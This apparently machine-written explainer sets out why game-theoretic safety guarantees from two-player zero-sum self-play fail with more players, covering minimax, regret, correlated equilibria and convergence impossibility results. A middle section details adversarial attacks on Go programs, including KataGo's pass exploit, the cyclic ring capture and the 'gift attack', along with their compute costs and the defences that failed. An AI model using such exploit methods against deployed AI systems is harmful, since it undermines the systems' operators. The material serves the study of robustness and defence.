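# Why safety guarantees from two-player zero-sum training fail in many-agent settings

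## Games, strategies and learning by self-play

In self-play, an AI agent learns by playing a game against copies or earlier versions of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go, chess and two-player poker. Each of these games has two players, and one wins exactly what the other loses. Under these conditions, some forms of self-play are mathematically guaranteed to approach a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. The guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, or to games in which both sides can gain or lose together. This is a serious limit because, as *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) points out, most real-world strategic situations involve more than two players.

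### The vocabulary of games

Karlin and Peres open their textbook *Game Theory, Alive* (2015) with a small betting game, Pick-a-Hand, which is enough to illustrate most of the terms. It has two *players*, Hider and Chooser. Hider puts either one gold coin in his left hand or two gold coins in his right. Chooser picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, and here it is simply the coins won or lost. Chooser's payoffs are these:

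| | One coin in the left hand | Two coins in the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

A *strategy* is a rule for playing. With a *pure strategy*, a player always makes the same choice in the same situation, such as "pick left". With a *mixed strategy*, the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities, such as "pick left two times in three". A Chooser who always picks left will win nothing from a Hider who has noticed. If she picks left with probability 2/3, she wins 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 of a coin on average when Hider uses his left hand, and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 when he uses his right. Hider therefore cannot lower her average, even if he knows her probabilities.

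A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against whatever the other players are doing. Against a Hider who always uses his left hand, Chooser's best response is to pick left every time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. At the equilibrium of Pick-a-Hand, both players choose left with probability 2/3. Either hand then earns Chooser 2/3 of a coin on average and costs Hider the same amount, so neither has a reason to switch.

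An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, which is easy to forget when only one combination is being considered. *Games in Normal Form* (2008), the opening chapter of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's textbook *Essentials of Game Theory*, gives the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Each is a *convention*, one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and works only if the others follow it too. Whether "keep left" is a good strategy therefore depends on what the other driver does.

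### Zero-sum does not mean two players

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Pick-a-Hand is zero-sum because Hider loses every coin that Chooser wins. A game whose payoffs add up to any other constant is equivalent, because subtracting the same amount from every player's score doesn't change their incentives. In a *general-sum game*, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so all players may gain or lose together.

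*Games in Normal Form* illustrates the general-sum case with two people who share an internet connection. Correct software slows down when the line is congested, and defective software doesn't. If both people run the correct version, each suffers a delay of 1 millisecond. If both run the defective one, each suffers 3. If only one of them runs the defective version, that person has no delay at all and the other has 4. Whatever the other person does, the defective version gives the shorter delay, so the only equilibrium is the one where both wait 3 milliseconds, although both would prefer 1. (This is the Prisoner's Dilemma in modern dress.)

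*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game with any number of players as zero-sum if their payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. This guarantees that the players' interests are exactly opposed only when there are two of them. If two players each gain one coin and a third loses two, the total is still zero, but the first two share an interest in the third player's loss. In their lecture slides *From Optimality to Equilibrium* (2006), Shoham and Leyton-Brown accordingly reserve the term "pure competition" for games with exactly two players.

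The zero-sum label means very little in a *many-player game*, one with three or more players. Adding a dummy player, who makes no meaningful choices and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero, turns any general-sum game into a zero-sum game. The original players still have exactly the same problems as before. A constant total therefore doesn't make a many-player game special in the way it does a *two-player zero-sum game*.

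The number of players in a game also depends on how many separate sets of interests there are, not how many people take part. Brown and Sandholm treat the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete, as a two-player zero-sum game because teammates share one objective and can communicate freely.

### Learning from one's own games

*Regret* is the simplest measure of how well a player is learning. It is how much more the player would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. Suppose Chooser plays thirty rounds of Pick-a-Hand, and Hider uses his left hand in ten and his right in twenty. Chooser would have earned 10 coins by always picking left and 40 by always picking right. If she won 25, her regret is 15. Many game-playing programs use regret to learn, by shifting probability towards the actions that would have earned them the most.

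The calculation takes Hider's thirty moves as given, but if Chooser always picked right, a real Hider would soon have stopped putting two coins there. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) argue in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* that comparison with a fixed action is too weak a standard for self-play, where the designer can build an algorithm to cooperate with its copies. Low regret for every player is also, in general, a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. It amounts only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play that no player would gain by leaving for one fixed action.

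In self-play, the same learner chooses the moves for every seat. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains language models on two-player zero-sum text games. Another language model wrote most of these games, which include variants of tic-tac-toe, betting games and negotiations. At the end of each game, the winner's seat receives +1 and the loser's −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. The training procedure then treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other as a fixed part of the environment, and makes the choices that led to a win more likely. It has to score the seats separately because the average result across both seats is always zero, however well the model plays.

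Li and colleagues give three reasons for using such games. The game engine computes the result, so no human has to judge the answers; the supply of games never runs out; and the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The benefits seem to carry over to other tasks. One small model's average score on thirteen reasoning benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after it learned from a larger model's self-play, and to 64.9 after it then trained by self-play itself. These results concern reasoning and do not show how the model would treat other agents.

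DiGiovanni and Zell use "self-play" in a slightly different sense, to mean a test in which copies of a finished algorithm play each other to see whether they are compatible. Like training by self-play, this test includes no agents other than the algorithm's own copies.

### Six-player poker

Most of the evidence on how self-play performs outside two-player zero-sum games comes from two games with more players. One is six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up as the hand goes on. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest contribution so far) or raise (put in more, up to everything they have). If all but one fold, the last player takes the pot. Otherwise the best five-card hand wins it.

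Brown and Sandholm give the stakes for their matches against professionals in the supplement to their paper. Before play begins, one player must put in $50 (the small blind) and the next $100 (the big blind). Everyone starts every hand with $10,000, so that each hand counts as a separate sample. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. At these stakes, winning 50 mbb/game means making $5 a hand on average. The game has six players and is zero-sum, because money only passes between them.

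### Diplomacy

The other game is Diplomacy, in which seven European powers of the early twentieth century compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 provinces. A power that holds 18 centres wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes the rules in detail. There are no dice, and all players write their orders in private and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit by adding strength to its attack or defence. An army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy, even if the two armies belong to different powers.

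Support orders in Diplomacy require coordination. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the support must exactly match the move, so two allies who both want to attack will fail if they disagree about who moves and who supports. Each way of dividing these roles can be a stable convention.

Many Diplomacy games end in a draw, which Bakhtin and colleagues score by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score about 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, which is the baseline for judging any result.

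In the "Press" version, players may send each other private messages, in "Public Press" everyone sees every message, and in "No Press" players cannot send messages. Players in "No Press" still signal through their orders. For example, where the rules allow invalid orders, Russia can propose an attack on England by ordering an impossible move.

Bakhtin and colleagues call No Press Diplomacy a zero-sum game, while Paquette and colleagues describe Diplomacy as a social dilemma, a conflict between individual and collective interest. Both descriptions are correct, because the total score is fixed, but players who are behind often join forces to stop the leader, and any two neighbours can gain by leaving each other alone and attacking a third.

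### Two meanings of "safe"

Game theorists and people who work on AI safety mean different things by "safe", and an argument can switch from one meaning to the other without anyone noticing.

In game theory, "safety" concerns a player's own payoff. The *secured payoff* of a strategy is the lowest average payoff it can earn, whatever the other players do. A *maxmin strategy* is one with the highest secured payoff. Karlin and Peres call it a "safety strategy", and DiGiovanni and Zell include "Safety" among their formal criteria, requiring an algorithm's average reward against any opponent to be no more than a small margin below the highest secured payoff.

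This safety is modest. In Pick-a-Hand, Hider's maxmin strategy limits his average loss to 2/3 of a coin per round, which is the best he can guarantee. A maxmin strategy "cannot lose on average" only if neither side has a built-in advantage or the players alternate sides. It may not win either. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even against everybody, including an opponent who always plays rock. Two-player zero-sum games are remarkable because the two players' maxmin strategies also form an equilibrium, which follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem.

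In AI safety, a safe system does no harm. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) defines harm as realised negative impact on users, systems or third parties, whether it results from an attack, an innocent mistake or a coordination error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents and describes research on multi-agent systems as ongoing.

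Showing that an agent will do no harm requires premises beyond the theorem. Suppose an agent negotiates prices for a company, and a proof shows that it will never do worse than a certain average price. The proof covers the company's payoff, but not the losses of customers the agent deceives, unless the payoff includes them. It also assumes that the other parties can make only the moves in the model, and it guarantees only an average, though a single disastrous contract might ruin the company. These gaps exist even in two-player zero-sum games, where the mathematical guarantees are strongest.

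### Copies and strangers

An agent in self-play meets a very narrow range of opponents. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a review of the field, the training population determines which opponents an agent learns to handle. An agent that does well with copies of itself may therefore be unsafe against other players. DiGiovanni and Zell discuss the S-Algorithm, in which each player repeats its last action as long as the reward meets a slowly adjusting aspiration level. In most repeated games, copies of the algorithm provably settle on an outcome that cannot be improved for all of them at once, but it has no guarantee of safety against a player who is not a copy.

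Experiments with language models give more mixed results. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of training the same small model on team games. Self-play raised the model's win rate on the training games from 56.7% to 68.6% in 40 steps, although it never met Gemma-3-27B, the opponent used in the other training methods. Self-play can therefore teach skills that work against unfamiliar opponents. With longer training, however, the model did better on new games if it had learned in a single seat, with frozen teammates and against that fixed opponent, than if it had controlled both teams. Because this comparison changes the games as well as the other players, it can't establish how self-play agents perform with unfamiliar players.

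## What self-play guarantees when two players have opposed interests

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that each player in a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average payoff, whatever the opponent does. Later work on learning showed that a program can find such a strategy by playing against itself.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time, and Column pays Row the amount in this table. When the amount is negative, Row pays Column.

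| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 3 | −1 |
| Second row | −1 | 1 |

If Row always plays the same row, a Column who notices can make her lose 1 every time, and if Column always plays the same column, Row can win at least 1 every time. So with pure strategies, Row can guarantee herself only −1, and Column can limit her only to 1. Where her payoff falls between those values depends on which player better predicts the other's choices.

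Mixed strategies close this gap. If Row plays the first row with probability p, she earns 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average against the first column, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against the second. Raising p increases the first average and lowers the second, so her worst case is best when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. She then averages 1/3 per round whatever Column does. The same calculation for Column shows that he can limit her to 1/3 by playing the first column a third of the time.

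Von Neumann's *minimax theorem* is that the gap closes like this in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Write U(x, y) for Row's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and Column plays y. Then:

max over x of [min over y of U(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of U(x, y)] = v

The left side is the most that Row can secure, and the right side is the least that Column can hold her to. The number v, the *value* of the game, is 1/3 here because the table favours Row. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, as a result, neither player in principle needs to adapt to the other.

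### From low regret to an equilibrium

Linear programming quickly finds these strategies for a game small enough to write out as a table. Go and no-limit poker are too large to write out this way. Self-play instead finds the strategies by keeping each player's regret low.

Suppose Row and Column play many rounds, and each ends with an average regret of at most e. Let u be Row's average payoff per round. Each player's *average strategy* is the mean of the probabilities they used over all rounds.

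Row's low regret means that no single row would have earned her more than u + e per round against the strategies Column used. A row's average payoff against those strategies equals its payoff against Column's average strategy, so no row earns more than u + e against that average strategy.

Column's average payoff is −u, because he pays whatever Row receives. His low regret means that no single column would have kept Row's average payoff below u − e. So Row's average strategy earns at least u − e against every column.

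When both players use their average strategies, Row's payoff must therefore lie between u − e and u + e. If only Row switched strategies, she could get at most u + e. If only Column switched, Row's payoff could fall no lower than u − e. Neither player can gain more than 2e by switching alone, so the pair is a *2e-equilibrium*. The value v also lies between u − e and u + e, so Row's average strategy guarantees her at least v − 2e against any opponent.

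This proof uses two special facts about the game:

- **The payoffs are exact opposites.** The same number u appears in both halves of the argument, so Column's success in learning limits what Row can gain, and also tells us what Row's strategy secures.
- **There is only one opponent to average over.** Column's average strategy contains everything about his play that affects how well each row would have done. With two opponents, Row's payoff would also depend on how often their choices coincided, and their separate averages do not record that.

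The proof also assumes that both players have low regret. This is a strong assumption about an unknown opponent, but it is easy to satisfy in self-play because the designer runs the learning algorithm for both players.

### Why the average settles when the latest strategy may not

The result concerns the average strategy, and the strategy a learner is using at any given moment can behave quite differently. *Fictitious play*, a procedure that G. W. Brown proposed soon after the first work on these games, shows this clearly. In every round, each player makes the best response to the other's average play so far. In the game above, suppose both players start with their first option and switch whenever two options look equally good. Row's choices then run as follows:

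| Rounds | Row plays | Share of first-row choices so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | First row | 100% |
| 4–12 | Second row | 25% |
| 13–18 | First row | 50% |
| 19–32 | Second row | 28% |

The share swings around its equilibrium value of one third by smaller and smaller amounts, but Row's current strategy never settles. When she plays the first row, Column moves to the second column. The second row is then better for her, so she switches to it, and he returns to the first column. At each point in this cycle she is playing a pure strategy, so an opponent who knew which one could make her lose 1.

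Robinson proved that average payoffs in fictitious play converge to the value in every two-player zero-sum game, but convergence can be very slow. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which Row wins 1 if both players pick the same one of n options, and nothing otherwise. If ties break in an unhelpful way, the error after t rounds may shrink only in proportion to 1/t^(1/n). With ten options, halving the error would take about a thousand times as many rounds. Standard regret-minimising algorithms need only four times as many. (In the researchers' preliminary simulations, random tie-breaking seemed to give the faster rate too.)

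Poker programs deal with the cycling by averaging their strategies over training. Brown and Sandholm's program learned by counterfactual regret minimisation, which tracks regret separately at each decision in the game. According to Brown and Sandholm, the method's guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies to the average strategy over all iterations, including the first, when the program plays at random. With some newer learning rules, the latest strategy also converges, as Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Securing Equal Share*.

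### The guarantee in four steps

Put together, these results give an argument for trusting an agent that learned by self-play:

1. Self-play reaches an equilibrium.
2. Equilibrium strategies found separately still fit together.
3. An equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against anyone.
4. So a deployed agent does no worse on average than the value, whoever it meets.

The regret proof supports step 1, but finite training only brings self-play within some margin of an equilibrium.

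Step 2 matters because an agent's real opponents will usually have been trained separately. Suppose two laboratories each compute an equilibrium of the same game, and Row's strategy from the first meets Column's from the second. Row's strategy guarantees Row at least v, and Column's strategy limits Row to at most v. Row therefore gets exactly v, and neither player can do better by switching strategies, so the new pair is also an equilibrium. This fails when drivers choose between keeping left and keeping right, because either choice is an equilibrium if both drivers follow it, but combining a strategy from each can cause a collision.

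"Anyone" in step 3 includes opponents who are incompetent, irrational or determined to do damage, and the agent needs no information about them. But, as in rock-paper-scissors, the agent may pass up easy winnings. Row could earn 3 per round from a Column who always played the first column, but only with a strategy that would lose 1 per round as soon as Column switched. Brown and Sandholm observe that in more complex games, even working out how to tie against an equilibrium strategy may be difficult, so opponents tend to lose through their own mistakes.

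Researchers can test a prediction from Step 4. A Go program at equilibrium that plays Black and White equally often should win at least half its games in the long run against any opponent.

### An opponent that beats superhuman Go programs

Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem's guarantee applies to equilibrium strategies, which a trained network only approximates. The network's *exploitability* measures this error as how much more than the game's value an opponent could earn by making the best response to it. Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate a Go network's exploitability exactly, but researchers can find a lower bound by training an opponent specifically to beat the network and counting how often that opponent wins.

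Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their target was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned mainly by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. More search makes KataGo stronger, and the amount per move, counted in *visits*, can range from almost nothing to millions.

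The researchers' *adversary* played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, and won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

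The researchers then trained a second adversary against the corrected version of KataGo, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, and it found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

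This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. An equilibrium player would have held the adversary to half. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

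The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, and KataGo is strong enough to beat professionals. The adversary, KataGo and amateurs therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as skill increases, which would mean that training against ever stronger copies leaves few gaps. This did not hold for KataGo, so strength against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that an agent is near equilibrium.

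A person can carry out the attack without access to the victim's network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it unaided. He won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. KataGo is much harder to beat in ordinary play. For an official match in 2026, the organisers gave Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, a two-stone head start and extra time to make the contest with KataGo roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

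The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without any further training. People have beaten both programs with the same method. An exploiter also beat a superhuman agent at a two-player version of Diplomacy.

These results are consistent with von Neumann's theorem. Step 1 failed because self-play produced a very strong player that was far from equilibrium, so steps 3 and 4 did not apply. The same gap between an equilibrium and a trained network affects theorems that model safety training for language models as a two-player zero-sum game.

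### Attempts to defend against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues continued training it against the improved networks, it recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

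Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others. One was a long arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The other defence replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The researchers trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. In each case, they then trained an adversary against the defended program:

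| Defended program | Adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with further attack positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

These defences did make attacks harder. The research institute FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board* that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. After the nine-round arms race, an adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, so attacking programs with limited search still took relatively little compute.

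The defended programs also seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. To a human player, the successive versions of the attack differ only slightly and are about equally easy to stop, but each was a new problem for the networks. One adversary found an unrelated weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

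Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. An agent whose only opponent has the same strength and way of reasoning may have little reason to explore unusual positions. If both copies misjudge rings, neither will try to exploit the other's mistake, so the training games will rarely reveal it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

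They suggest two ways forward. One is to train against a much larger collection of attacks. Blocking any fixed attack takes little compute, but finding new ones takes a lot. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. The other is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that keep a varied population of opponents or aim more directly at an equilibrium. One such method has worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree 10^175 times larger than Go's.

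### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the networks again in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers. They had the original cyclic adversary play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained the ring pattern. It succeeded in 70.44% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

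That is a large improvement in recognising rings, but a weak test of security, because the researchers used an existing adversary instead of training a new one against their network. KataGo's earlier defence also did well against the original adversary until further training restored the attack. The two networks also learned from a million games between strong human players, so the experiment cannot show whether self-play with the mixed design would avoid the weakness.

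According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August. The developers describe these networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The ratings in the log come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure strength against closely related networks. To measure exploitability, researchers would have to train new adversaries against the transformer networks and report how much compute it took to beat them.

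## Why self-play need not reach an equilibrium in other games

Step 1 of the argument for trusting a self-play agent is that self-play reaches an equilibrium. This step relies on the regret proof, which works only for two-player zero-sum games. If the players' interests are not exactly opposed, or if there are more than two players, every player can have low regret and still want to change strategy.

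### Where the regret proof breaks

Suppose Row and Column each still have an average regret of at most e, but their payoffs no longer sum to zero. Row averages u per round and Column averages w. Their low regret still means that Row could not earn more than u + e by playing any single row against Column's average strategy, and Column could not earn more than w + e by playing any single column against Row's.

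In a zero-sum game, w is −u, which keeps Row's payoff close to u when both players use their average strategies. In a general-sum game, her payoff can fall far below u even when another row would still earn her nearly u, so she would gain a lot by switching.

With three players, even the upper limits fail. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and a third bets on whether their choices will match, winning 1 if she is correct and losing 1 if she isn't. If the first two both go left in odd rounds and right in even rounds, a bet on "match" wins every time. Each of them goes left half the time, just as they would if they each flipped their own coin. But against two players flipping coins, the same bet wins only half the time and earns nothing on average. The separate averages are the same in both cases because they leave out whether the two players moved together. This is true whether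 or not the three payoffs add up to zero.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Low regret does still guarantee something. Let μ be a probability distribution over combinations of actions, with one action for each player. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if, for every player i and every fixed action a′:

average of uᵢ(a) ≥ average of uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)

Here a is a combination of actions drawn from μ, a₋ᵢ is the other players' part of it, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The condition means that no player would prefer to commit to one fixed action before the draw while the others play the actions drawn for them.

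MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, describe such patterns in terms of a mediator who recommends an action to each player, as traffic lights do for drivers. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent of each other. A *correlated equilibrium* is an intermediate case, in which no player can gain by deviating from their recommendation even after seeing it.

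If every player's average regret over a long training run is at most e, no fixed action would have earned any player more than e extra per round on average. The distribution of play in a round picked at random from the run therefore meets the definition above to within e. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result, and it holds for any finite game with any number of players. It guarantees only that the record of play approaches the *set* of coarse correlated equilibria, so the record may keep moving within that set.

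### How a deployed agent loses the correlation

In this game, Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the players alternate during training, both choosing A in odd rounds and both choosing B in even rounds. Each then averages 1.5. Row's best fixed action is A, which would have earned her 2 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 1. Column's best fixed action is B, which would also have averaged 1. Neither player has any regret, so the alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

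Now the designer deploys the two strategies separately. Row's average strategy, which MacQueen and Wright call her *marginal strategy*, is to choose A half the time, and Column's is the same. If they choose independently, they both pick A in a quarter of rounds and both pick B in another quarter. Each averages 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, half of what they earned in training. Row could raise her average to 1 by always choosing A, so the pair of strategies is not an equilibrium.

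This happens even though both strategies come from the same training run and both players choose A exactly as often as before. The game has equilibria in which both players always choose A, both always choose B, or Row chooses A with probability 2/3 and Column chooses A with probability 1/3, but the training found none of them.

Players can also lose by failing to coordinate. In an example from MacQueen and Wright, each player loses 1 if their actions don't match, while if they match, one player gains 1 and the other gets 0. Alternating between the two matches earns each player 0.5 on average, but if both players independently choose each action half the time, each loses 0.25 on average.

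This kind of correlation can develop without an external signal such as a traffic light. Learners in the same training run respond to the same history, so their choices can come to depend on each other. New opponents do not share that history. An agent that remembered which round it was in could keep alternating, but this would help only if its new opponent followed the same schedule.

### Shapley's cycle

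Correlation of this kind arises without deliberate alternation in a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. He used it to show that fictitious play, in which players respond to each other's past averages, can fail to converge. In a common version of the game, both players choose X, Y or Z. Row earns 1 if the letters match. Column earns 1 if his letter comes right after hers, with X following Z. All other payoffs are zero. At the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time, and each earns 1/3 on average.

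Suppose both start with X and keep their current letter whenever two letters look equally good:

| Rounds | Row plays | Column plays | Who earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Row |
| 2–3 | X | Y | Column |
| 4–7 | Y | Y | Row |
| 8–14 | Y | Z | Column |
| 15–26 | Z | Z | Row |
| 27–45 | Z | X | Column |
| 46–74 | X | X | Row |

Column sees that Row has mostly played X, so he moves to Y. Once Y has become his most common letter, Row moves to Y too. When Y becomes her most common letter, Column moves to Z, and the two keep cycling through the letters in this way. Each player switches only after the other's new letter has become their most common over the whole history of play, so each stretch between switches is longer than the last, eventually by about 47%.

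Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, the averages never converge. In the long run, each letter's share of Row's past play keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

Regret stays low throughout. After 641 rounds, at the end of another stretch, Row has earned 257 and could have earned 263 with her best single letter. Column has earned 384 and could have earned 390. Both have an average regret of less than 0.01, so the joint record is very close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if the players then used their average strategies independently, Column's average payoff would drop from 0.60 to 0.38, although he could get 0.61 by always playing X.

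### Learners who know only their own payoffs

Replacing fictitious play, an old and crude method, with a better learning rule doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied a very broad class of rules they call *uncoupled*, in which a player's adjustments can depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to Nash equilibrium, even if every game under consideration has only one equilibrium. The theorem covers smooth rules with no randomness and no memory beyond the current strategies, and it doesn't assume that the players are rational or even trying to improve.

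One of their proofs uses a three-player game by James Jordan in which each player has two options. Player 1 wants to choose differently from Player 2, Player 2 from Player 3, and Player 3 from Player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each option half the time.

Suppose Player 3's payoffs change slightly, so that Player 1 must choose her first option, say, 51% of the time to keep Player 3 indifferent between the two options, while the other two players stay at 50%. A rule that converges in this new game must leave Player 1 at 51% once everyone is at the new equilibrium. But her own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must adjust her play in the same way in both. It therefore also leaves her at 51% in the original game when the other two are at 50%, instead of moving her back toward 50%.

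The same argument applies to Players 2 and 3. Since no player corrects their own drift, the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink must add up to zero. The disturbances therefore can't all shrink, so the equilibrium is not stable in the way the theorem requires.

This argument does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, because a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in general. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, only half seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law" under which there must be some coordination in either the equilibrium or the learning process.

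In self-play, the designer usually knows every player's payoffs and could write a rule that uses them all. The theorem doesn't exclude such a rule. But standard regret minimisation is uncoupled, because it shifts each player towards the actions that would have earned *that player* more.

### Learners who know everything

In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues dropped the restriction on what players know. Their rules can use all the payoffs, but must be continuous and deterministic and must leave play unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. A rule counts as convergent only if some continuous measure of progress falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. They found a two-player game with three options per player for which no convergent rule of this kind exists.

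The equilibria of this game form a closed loop. If play from every starting point approached the loop while some quantity steadily decreased, it would smoothly shrink the space of all strategies into a thin tube around the loop. This is impossible because the tube has a hole through the middle and the space of strategies has none.

The result is limited because the game is *degenerate*, meaning that its loop of equilibria depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for these Milionis and colleagues give a rule that works, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. They also extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria in a family of games that is not vanishingly rare, but only for rules that stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The impossibility does not apply to rules that use randomness. A rule that jumps to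 random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium, though this can take exponentially long.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Moving straight towards an equilibrium requires knowing where it is. In a two-player zero-sum game, linear programming finds an equilibrium in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with three players. Chen and Deng soon proved the same for two-player general-sum games.

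Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class PPAD. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve all of them quickly. PPAD covers problems in which a solution must exist for a particular reason. An enormous network of one-way paths that never branch or merge illustrates it. Given the start of one path, there must be an end somewhere, and the task is to find one. Following the path will work, but it may take exponentially many steps. The better-known idea of NP-completeness doesn't fit this problem, because NP-complete problems seem to get much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists, and John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium.

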